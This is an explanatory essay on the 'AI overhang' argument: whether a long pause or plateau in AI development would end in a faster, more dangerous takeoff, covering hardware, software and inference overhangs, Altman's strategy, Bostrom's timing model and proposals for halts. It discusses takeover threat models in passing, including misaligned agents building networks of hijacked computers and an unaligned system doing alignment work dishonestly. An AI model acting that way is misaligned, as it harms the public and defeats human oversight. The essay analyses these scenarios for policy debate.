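# Fast takeoff after a long delay: the AI overhang argument

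## What an overhang is and how a quiet period could build one

An AI overhang is the gap between existing AI capability and what developers could quickly reach with resources they already have. The idea comes up mostly in disputes over whether slowing AI down would make it safer. Some people argue that a long delay before very powerful AI could be more dangerous than steady progress, because chips, algorithms and money would pile up and developers would then use them all at once. Others think the extra time would be worth having even if it ended in a rush, or doubt that much would pile up.

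Two worlds could reach the same level of AI in 2036 by different paths. In the first, AI improves in ten equal steps, one a year for ten years. In the second, it hardly improves for eight years, and then all ten steps come in the last two, so this world passes through the final stages five times as fast. Its first eight years are a quiet period, a time when the most advanced, or frontier, systems improve slowly or not at all.

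*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, poses a smaller version of the choice, between two years of steady progress and two flat years followed by an instantaneous jump to the same level. AI Impacts leans towards steady progress, arguing that time is most valuable near the end, when safety researchers have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what a dangerous one looks like. Both paths end on the same date, but a real pause would probably move that date, and much of the disagreement is about how far.

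### Timelines, takeoff and the inputs to progress

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and a shorter transition is a faster takeoff. The two can vary separately, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has sorted possible futures into a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. According to the overhang argument, however, a longer timeline tends to bring a faster takeoff.

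People measure takeoff from different starting points. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it from when AI could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to when AI could do all of them. In his January 2023 model, as the blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, this takes about three years, and reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work, takes at most one more.

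A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, but fast growth can also follow a smooth curve. Astral Codex Ten compares the smooth kind to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any point is barely higher than the one a millimeter away. An overhang could produce either smooth growth or a discontinuity. If developers spend ten times as much on each new model, growth is steep, but every model gives some warning of the next. If one missing idea suddenly makes existing machines far more useful, there may be no warning.

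AI progress depends on four inputs. Chips supply computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Algorithms and training methods determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one figure, "effective compute". Money pays for chips and staff, and data is the text and other material from which models learn. Chips are the easiest of these to imagine piling up, since factories can keep making them while the largest training runs are paused. Experience is harder to stockpile, because it comes from doing the runs. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

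### The rival senses of "overhang"

In its oldest sense, an overhang is hardware that already exists when the right software is developed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Hard takeoff* in December 2008. Processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fired perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Yudkowsky argued that getting AI right could therefore produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

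Two years later Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued this more fully in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They began with a popular forecast that computing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will follow within another two decades, and that such AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The weak point is the claim about software. Sandberg observed in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had not improved to match. Shulman and Sandberg therefore considered what would follow if software were the bottleneck.

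The argument then compares two cases. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system appears as soon as the richest project can just afford to run it. Little computing power is left for more copies, and further growth can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If software holds AI back, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough to run a human-level system, and when the missing insight comes, the developer can immediately run many copies, or larger and faster ones. Takeoff should therefore be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. The conclusion depends on the software arriving all at once, because if it improved gradually, developers would use the spare hardware along the way.

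*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as saying that every year without the algorithm for AI adds to the overhang, until the first AI runs on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. Nick Bostrom used the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how fast change would come after human-level AI. The standard short definition, from AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. If the software comes first, the earliest powerful systems are expensive and rare.

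In a second sense, an overhang exists when training runs are much smaller than developers could afford. Andy Jones raised this possibility in July 2020, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, just after OpenAI had released GPT-3. The model had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending some $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on capital investment, so a model a hundred times larger was well within their means. Jones thought their executives only had to take language models seriously, though chip supply could also be a constraint. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, and he noted that several companies scaling up a hundredfold together could exhaust the supply. He soon came to think a hundredfold jump within 18 months was very unlikely, but he still believed that budgets could grow enormously.

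Disbelief caused the gap in 2020, but a law that capped the size of training runs would open the same gap. AI Impacts was considering this case in 2023 when it wrote that an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission. One could measure the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

Both of these are compute overhangs, in which more chips are available than the AI systems of the day use. A software overhang consists of known but unused algorithms and training methods, or of large efficiency gains that are easy to find. The two often overlap. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines the term by new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before, so the hardware looks idle only in hindsight. Software overhang matters separately because AI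 systems might use it up by themselves. If they became good enough at improving AI algorithms, each improvement would speed the next without any new chips, which is called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

By 2023 people used "overhang" so loosely that *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) recommended dropping the term, or at least defining it on every use. Its author had asked friends what it meant and got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That definition is nearly useless, because human-level AI would need very little hardware with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement is almost always true. The important quantity is how much compute one laboratory could use with the algorithms it has.

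### Training a model and running it

The third sense applies even when hardware has not outpaced software and nobody is holding back. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. In training, a developer passes an enormous amount of text through the model, adjusting the model slightly as it goes. Running the finished model, or inference, means producing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and a single copy producing 40 tokens a second would take nearly 12,000 years to produce that many. To finish training in a reasonable time, the developer uses thousands of chips, which are then free to run the model.

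*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) gives figures for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 chips. One H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of that generation, can produce about 2,000 tokens a second running the model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each. The cluster could therefore run about 1.2 million copies at once (24,000 × 50).

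More generally, the developer can run N = sC / (Tr) copies of the model, where C is the compute used in training, T is the time training took, s is the share of the training chips then used to run the model, and r is the compute each copy needs per second. In a sample problem that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, C is 10^32 FLOP, T is four months (about 10^7 seconds), s is a tenth and r is 10^16 FLOP per second. That yields 100 million copies, which the developer could set to work on AI research.

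It is uncertain whether a human-level system would have so wide a gap between the computing power needed to train it and to run it. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a model three times the size may take nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run, as a reader commented on AI Impacts' post. By that estimate, the gap widens with scale. A new method that needed smaller training clusters would narrow it. It is also unclear how much more many copies could achieve than one. Readers of the 2024 calculation objected that a million identical minds might share the same blind spots, and that the world already has eight billion human minds.

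One running copy of a model does not necessarily do the work of one person. The research institute Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would imply about 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person one hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That estimate covers only the kinds of task GPT-5 could do, and there were many it could not.

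### Imposed pauses and natural plateaus

A quiet period can be an imposed pause, caused by something outside the field such as a law, a treaty or a war, or a natural pause (a plateau), caused by technical difficulty in the field itself. Evidence about one kind often has little bearing on the other.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and Sandberg, and Tallinn were all writing about natural plateaus. The danger they describe could arise without any policy, if AI results disappointed for years while hardware kept improving. Sandberg worried that hardly anyone would be ready, because most groups would by definition not anticipate a breakthrough after years of failure, and few have an incentive to maintain costly safeguards against something that looks unlikely. He mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of computer chips, but asked who would want to.

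An imposed pause differs from a natural plateau because developers already know what they would do if they could. AI Impacts sets out two simplified models. In one, laboratories return to an underlying curve of progress once the restriction ends, so after a three-year pause they progress faster than normal towards the level they would otherwise have reached. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, the field stays three years behind for good, and there is no overhang. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between and does not say where. It adds that the restriction must also end suddenly, or developers must evade it. This second condition has no counterpart in a natural plateau. Laboratories cannot catch up while a cap on training runs stays in force and nobody can get round it.

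The gap between the compute needed to train a new model and the compute needed to run it determines how many copies a developer can run on the first day, whatever caused the delay.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk grows with the time the world spends in a given condition, such as a given level of AI capability. The risk of nuclear war accumulates this way. Step risk comes from advancing to a higher level, such as by creating the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk but may reduce step risk by giving safety researchers longer to prepare. According to the overhang argument, waiting can also make the step bigger, which cancels some of the benefit of that preparation.

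### The position in late 2026

Neither kind of pause is under way. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Progress is speeding up, partly because AI has begun to help with its own development.

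*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes the recent boom as the release of an overhang. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers. Developers drew on all of this, and by May 2026 they faced a shortage of computing power, with rents rising even for four-year-old H100s. The kind of idle hardware that worried people in 2010 is now scarce. Absorbing it took more than three years, which is quick for an industry but very slow compared with the overnight transformation that early writers feared.

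Any future acceleration would now start from a larger stock of chips, algorithms, money and capable models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips manufacturers can make in about two years could run at least tens of millions of agents, and perhaps hundreds of millions, on the strongest current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Much of the existing stock is also outside the leading AI developers. According to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A pause, a treaty or a technical stall would therefore begin from a high level. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would stop the next model but leave a developer free to set millions of copies of the current one to work on better algorithms, unless the cap covered that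 too.

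## The case that a long delay ends in the most dangerous takeoff

The best-known statement of this argument is a short passage in Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. OpenAI uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that "many of us" thought the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because they would leave less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

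Altman named the safest combination but did not rank the other three. OpenAI was more cautious about the last stages of the transition than this passage alone suggests. It expected them to go quickly even if the first stages were slow, and it thought the leading developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

Two writers outside OpenAI later reconstructed the full argument, aiming for a version that Altman would accept as his own, although neither of them entirely believed it. They argued that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or discontinuous one, and more likely if AI comes early. They also argued that a month during takeoff does more for safety than a month before it. If all of that is right, it can be worth giving up months before takeoff to gain months during it.

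The same writers conceded that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better than Altman's choice, because it offers as much time during takeoff and more time beforehand. The case for starting early therefore depends on that combination being hard to achieve.

### Why an early takeoff might be a slow one

A slow takeoff is supposed to be safer because safety work can keep up with it. Developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, if it is not too much stronger. Governments and the public see weak systems misbehave before strong ones arrive. But more companies and states also get powerful models along the way than if one developer jumped far ahead. The two writers thought an early start would limit this spread, because the lead would probably stay with a few Western companies.

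The first reason to expect an early takeoff to be slow, given by Shulman and Sandberg, is that little spare hardware would be available. They said that new computing technologies, larger budgets and a moratorium on large training runs could increase the supply later.

Some readers of Altman's essay thought he had this backwards. In 2023 companies were spending far less on compute than they could have raised, so if AGI had arrived almost immediately, they could have scaled it up a great deal. Another reader replied that Altman was probably thinking of how ten years of better chips would let a small cluster or even a laptop run the same system. Both points are sound, and whether unspent money or better chips would create the larger overhang depends on when AGI arrives. The first objection has weakened since 2023 because developers have spent much of that money and now complain of a chip shortage.

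Altman's conduct is hard to reconcile with this reason for going early. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that someone worried about a compute overhang would not try to expand the supply of AI chips. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Strictly speaking, chips that developers use immediately are not an overhang, but they do add to the stock available for a later breakthrough. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt Altman's motives more than the argument, which could be right even if he adopted it for convenience.

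The second reason is that coordination would get harder during a delay. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories worked at the frontier, all in the West, and most publicly accepted that AI was dangerous. Training took so much computing power that it was easy to see who was doing it. The two writers expected that, with time, more companies would catch up, employees would leave to found rivals, and China would join in.

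Some of this crowding has happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the gap between American companies at a few months and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the field grew crowded during three years of very fast progress, so this is poor evidence about what would happen during a delay. Haste may even have contributed to the crowding. One of Altman's readers thought that releasing ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race, which would mean that OpenAI both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

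Some people also doubt that takeoff speed depends on timing at all. After Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, Soares replied in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* that he expected a sharp change regardless of how gradually OpenAI released its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI now expects steady, incremental improvement rather than a single dramatic breakthrough. Either belief weakens the case for hurrying. If a jump is coming anyway, starting early only brings it closer, and if progress is naturally smooth, waiting is less likely to produce a jump.

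### Why a late month might be worth more than an early one

There are three main arguments for the value of late time, and the most important is that researchers learn most from the most capable systems. In OpenAI's experience, the best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post surveying a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a strategy built on this idea, called a "surgical pause". The leading developers would carry on until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals would need to catch up. However, they may not know when they have reached that point or how large their lead is.

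The later stages of AI development also bring more warning incidents. A 2023 open letter with thousands of signatures asked for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Incidents had more effect in 2026. After a string of them, above all the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, researchers who had sounded optimistic a few months earlier became alarmed, and *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* said a pause or slowdown had become fairly likely. A field stuck at a low level of capability would produce few such incidents, because few of its systems could cause them.

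Regulation tends to follow events. Governments need to see a problem, draft a rule, pass it and set up an agency to enforce it, and a rule written before the systems exist may miss what is dangerous about them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If a legislature takes two years to go from an incident to an enforceable law, it has at most a year left in a three-year takeoff, and a one-year takeoff ends before the law is ready. This slowness is also a reason to use the years before takeoff to prepare a framework, which lawmakers could adjust after the first serious incident.

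Even if a late month is worth more than an early one, whether a pause does harm depends on how many late months it removes for each early month it adds. Suppose hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress and a pause stops only the work on algorithms. After six months, hardware gains would let developers make three months' worth of progress at once. The pause adds six early months and removes three late ones, so it does harm only if a late month is worth more than two early ones. A pause that also stopped hardware would remove hardly any late months, while one that barely slowed algorithms would remove nearly as many as it added.

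### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on the difference between early and late time. He asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. Because they will die anyway if nothing changes, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if they survive its launch, because its medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

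Launching later can be better still, if safety work lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, so researchers can study only its precursors. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year during this phase. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment. Researchers can run the real system in confinement, probe it and use it for safety research, and Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

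These rates compound, and they make the start of Phase 2 extremely valuable. Its first three and a half months cut the risk by about 30%, which would take seven years in Phase 1 at 5% a year.

The best pause is therefore short and comes at the end, a policy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Bostrom finds that the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk. If the decision-maker can also choose how long it takes to reach AGI, the best plan at a 20% risk is to get AGI immediately and then pause, launching 1.3 years from now instead of about 10.3.

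This result depends a good deal on Bostrom's assumptions, including the safety windfall, which is plausible but unmeasured. Much of the reason to hurry is also that people keep dying of ordinary causes. If he assumes instead that medicine cuts the background death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes possible, and also gives more weight to the distant future, the best pause in the 50% case grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He leaves out future generations, an omission that would matter a great deal to anyone whose main fear is human extinction, and he says the best timing overall may be different.

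The model also contains no overhang, since it does not include takeoff speed and a longer Phase 1 always lowers the risk. It supports the claim that late time is worth more, but it gives no reason to think that a delay makes takeoff faster. Bostrom raises the overhang separately, in his list of ways a pause could go wrong. He adds that the world would face the sudden advances without having had time to adjust to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them. He also fears that pausing too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

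In November 2026, Anthropic made a short delay of the kind Amodei favors, putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, WSOC-TV reported. Amodei called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" but still opposed stopping development. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months. If time late in development is more valuable than time early on, each month of it now has to cover more progress.

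### What researchers can learn in the quiet years

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would stagnate without new frontier models. In her view, researchers need to try methods, see them fail and correct them, and a pause would limit them to systems they could already manage fairly well.

Belrose's main evidence was the period before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and relied on theory and small experiments. According to *Pause For Thought*, she thought this armchair work, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had been worse than useless because it led the field into dead ends that still confused it. Others in the debate replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had roughly described the direction that later alignment research took.

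The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a quiet period that starts now. Researchers then had nothing like the systems they worried about, but a pause today would leave them with models that write software and carry out long tasks. Soares argued in 2023 that if progress on capabilities stopped, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, such as finding out how existing models work inside. He expected developers to keep outpacing safety research if nothing changed. Belrose's point is stronger for a long plateau than for a short pause, because the work that present models allow would eventually run out. It is also stronger if the final systems turn out to be very different from today's. Bostrom's figures for Phase 1 fall between these positions, because researchers who have only precursors to study still make progress, but slowly.

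### Is late and fast the worst combination?

The four combinations differ in how much time they allow before and during takeoff, and in how much hardware is waiting.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Little time before, much time during, little spare hardware | Little time before, little time during, little spare hardware |
| **Late arrival** | Much time before, much time during, spare hardware that developers use up gradually | Much time before, little time during, much spare hardware |

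A late, slow takeoff is the best of the four combinations of timing and speed, as defenders of an early start admit. An early, slow takeoff comes second if time late in AI development is worth much more than time early on. It is harder to say whether an early or a late fast takeoff is worse.

If Altman's strategy fails, it leads to an early and fast takeoff. Developers hurry in the hope of a slow takeoff, but it turns out to be fast for technical reasons, and they have given up years for nothing. One reader of the two writers' reconstruction estimated the gamble with rough numbers. Suppose that in one possible world, technology makes takeoff fast whatever anyone does, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In another, overhangs largely set the pace, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25%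 with hurrying and 3% without. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 50% figure, which is a guess.

On time alone, a late, fast takeoff should be better than an early, fast one, because it is just as short but follows more years of preparation. Bostrom's rates give a sense of how much those years could reduce the risk, if one treats the months of a takeoff like the first months of his Phase 2. The table compares ten extra quiet years with the time in Phase 2 that would reduce the risk by the same amount.

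| Fall in risk per quiet year | Fall over ten quiet years | Time in Phase 2 with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 month |
| 5% | 40% | 10 months |
| 10% | 65% | about 5 years |

At 5% a year, ten quiet years do as much good as the first ten months of Phase 2. Counting only the time researchers have, a late takeoff would therefore come out ahead of an early one lasting six months, even if the late one were instantaneous. At 1% a year, it would come out behind if it lasted less than about three months. The comparison probably overstates the value of time during a takeoff, since researchers would be working on a system that keeps changing, while the system in Bostrom's pause stays the same.

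So the argument depends heavily on how much people learn during the delay. But even if they learn nothing, a late fast takeoff would be no more dangerous than an early one unless the delay itself increased the danger, by adding hardware, adding rivals or letting institutions become less vigilant.

Extra hardware is the best supported of these harms. It would allow more copies of the first human-level system to run, which could shorten a takeoff from a year to a few months. The effect is largest if limited hardware would have slowed an early takeoff. If AI systems can improve their own algorithms quickly on a modest number of chips, an early takeoff would already be about as fast as a late one.

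A quiet period makes rivals more dangerous mainly when it slows some developers and not others. If the leader stops, everyone else can catch up, and *Pause For Thought* raises this objection to an American pause that China does not join. A natural plateau can have the same effect, because followers can copy what the leader has already done while the leader looks for the next step. When the breakthrough comes, several projects may be able to use it, and any that stopped to test would risk falling behind. A pause that covered every serious competitor would not have this effect while it held, although cheaper computing would gradually make it harder to enforce.

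Institutions can lose interest in AI risk even when the technology is moving quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Amodei's complaint that talk of AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then gave way to talk of opportunity, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". If attention can drift that far during a boom, it would probably drift further during a decade of disappointing results, which was Sandberg's worry about a breakthrough after years of failure. But the alarm that followed the incidents of 2026 shows that concern can return within months, which is fast enough for a takeoff lasting several years but too slow for one lasting a few weeks.

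A lull of this kind is more likely in a natural plateau than in an imposed pause. A government that restricts training runs has to inspect data centers and require companies to report what they are doing, so some people would be watching AI closely throughout. Political support could still fade, for instance if nothing bad happened for years and voters came to see the restrictions as a mistake. But if progress had simply stalled, there would be no inspectors, and governments would have little reason to hire any until it resumed.

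## The case that delay is safer even if it leaves an overhang

A ten-year pause might end in a rush that shortens the last stage of AI development from two years to one. The pause would still have added ten years, though these are probably less valuable than the lost year, which may be especially valuable. People who favor delay think most realistic cases look like this, and that those who argue for hurrying count the lost year but overlook the ten added ones.

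*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, makes the case for delay by separating two claims that people often confuse. The first is that an overhang makes a pause harmful overall, and the second is that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it gives little reason to oppose a pause unless the pause also has major downsides of other kinds.

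The argument that a pause would be harmful overall needs two premises. The first is that most progress in alignment must come from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that, when AI reaches any given level, researchers would know less about aligning it than they would have known at that level without a pause. The essay accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second.

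Critics of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would only replace gradual progress with sudden progress. This is a good objection if the pause doesn't delay dangerous AI. If it does, the extra time has some value, and *Pause For Thought* lists it as a real benefit. Six months was too short to test the objection anyway, since most people in the debate thought companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model.

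### The time gained and the time lost

The direct effect of a pause is that dangerous AI arrives later, and the overhang is a second-order effect of that delay. According to the essay, we should expect the direct effect to be larger unless the details show otherwise. Sometimes the second-order effect is larger, as when putting out every small forest fire lets so much dead wood build up that the next fire is worse than all the small ones would have been.

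The time developers would take to use up the overhang matters most here. A pause cannot remove more late time than there would have been without it. The author expects a takeoff without a pause to last perhaps a couple of years, so a pause would remove much late time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If they needed two years or more, it would remove none. The author doubts that they could do it within a year, because some steps cannot begin until others finish. Demand for chips, research and skilled staff would also fall during a pause, although readers of the essay disputed this, especially for chips.

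The faster AI is expected to advance in the final stage of its development, the less time a pause can take away from that stage. This is awkward for people who value time late in development because they expect AI to advance quickly then.

Even a short period of work during the takeoff could reduce the risk a great deal, however. Under Bostrom's rates, the risk falls by 5% a year before there is a real AGI to work on, and quickly in the first months of work on one. If an overhang shortened a takeoff from two years to six months, the lost eighteen months would, at those rates, have reduced the risk by about as much as five years of work before AGI. A ten-year pause would then be safer than no pause, and a two-year pause less safe, if both shortened the takeoff by that much. A two-year pause would probably leave a smaller overhang, though, so it might shorten the takeoff by less.

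This argument is weakest for someone who expects a very slow takeoff. If the final stage would otherwise last ten years, an overhang could remove nearly all of that time. The essay gives three reasons to expect a slow takeoff: extra intelligence might bring sharply diminishing returns, it might never produce sudden gains in what AI can do, or careful alignment at each step might let people control the rise in capabilities. The essay calls these implausible, and adds that if the first were true, AI would not be very dangerous anyway. But it acknowledges that it offers no real argument against a very slow takeoff. Those who expect steady, incremental progress, as OpenAI now does, therefore have more reason to worry about an overhang than those who expect a fast takeoff.

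Whether a steady climb or a late jump is safer also depends on how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. Suppose AI improves by one step a year on the steady path, while on the other a cap holds it at its starting level for nine years before the jump. If AI becomes dangerous at the tenth step, the steady path gives people nine years to practice on weaker models. If it becomes dangerous at the third, the steady path gets there in the third year, and the cap delays that by six years.

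Delay helps most when danger is close, because a five-year pause gains little if superintelligence would not have arrived within five years anyway. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that is right, even a short pause would fall within the dangerous years.

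### Whether hurrying would make takeoff gradual

Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe that an early start would produce a slow takeoff in the first place. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a website that answers readers' questions, one of which is *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*

They reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level slowly by human standards but quickly by evolutionary ones, and other animals had no time to adapt. Similarly, an AI that occupied a large share of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs smarter than people and thousands of times faster. There is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city while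 a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

The light bulb comparison shows that much more efficient thinking is physically possible, but not how soon an AI could achieve it. The size of the hardware stock also still matters even if there are thresholds, because an AI that made itself a thousand times more efficient would have more chips to run on after a long delay than before it. The reply is good evidence against counting on a safe early takeoff, but much weaker evidence that waiting adds no danger.

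Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the chips freed at the end of training would create an overhang even after an early start.

Their main objection, which has little to do with hardware, is that nobody knows how to train an AI system to reliably care about what its designers want. Developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and getting stronger ones sooner does not show developers how to solve this problem. When Soares commented on Altman's draft in 2023, he said he did not think releasing weak systems step by step would help with problems that people must solve on the first attempt. He suspected that this approach was a rationalization for carrying on with exciting work.

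Soares also thinks some alignment research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI needs 1,000 person-years of work. People working in parallel can do 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four strands of 25 years each, which extra staff cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the work that does so also completes all 900 parallel years.

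In this model a quiet year is worth as much as any other. Thirty quiet years followed by an instant jump would leave enough time to finish the work, but a steady 24-year climb would not. The numbers are invented, so they only illustrate the disagreement. A critic in a later discussion of pauses replied that progress depends on more than calendar time, because smarter AIs can speed up research, both as assistants and as subjects of experiments. If they can shorten the 25-year strands of research, later years become more valuable again.

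Pessimism about alignment also makes an overhang look less dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if a rapid improvement in AI software is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10% and a chip shortage would have prevented the rapid improvement, a large stockpile of chips could make things much worse. Dismissing the overhang is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook, but not with a moderate estimate of the risk.

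### Why not wait and pause at the end

People who most value extra time late in AI development might prefer a "surgical pause", a halt just before AI becomes dangerous. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Stop AI Now* that this plan works only if developers know where the danger begins, they stop before reaching it, and nobody undermines their ability to stop in the meantime. He doubts all three conditions will be met. Each year of waiting also makes a halt harder, as AI companies get richer and more chips go into more data centers.

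The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, has proposed a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and give a further reason not to put off the halt. If developers have trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

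An overhang is more dangerous if the pause starts when models are already close to dangerous capability, because a single defector could use the idle chips to close the remaining gap quickly. An earlier pause also leaves idle chips and may still be followed by faster catch-up growth, but there is a larger gap to close.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that researchers can rely on AI to do the alignment work during a short pause at the end. The first AGIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly. Stronger ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build, and an unaligned system may not do the work honestly.

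### Going slowly later

Some people who agree that the world should slow down still object to a long halt. They prefer a controlled takeoff, in which governments jointly supervise slow progress and use each generation of AI for safety research. One of their objections to MIRI's proposal was that it would be unwise to stop for thirty years and then go through takeoff very quickly.

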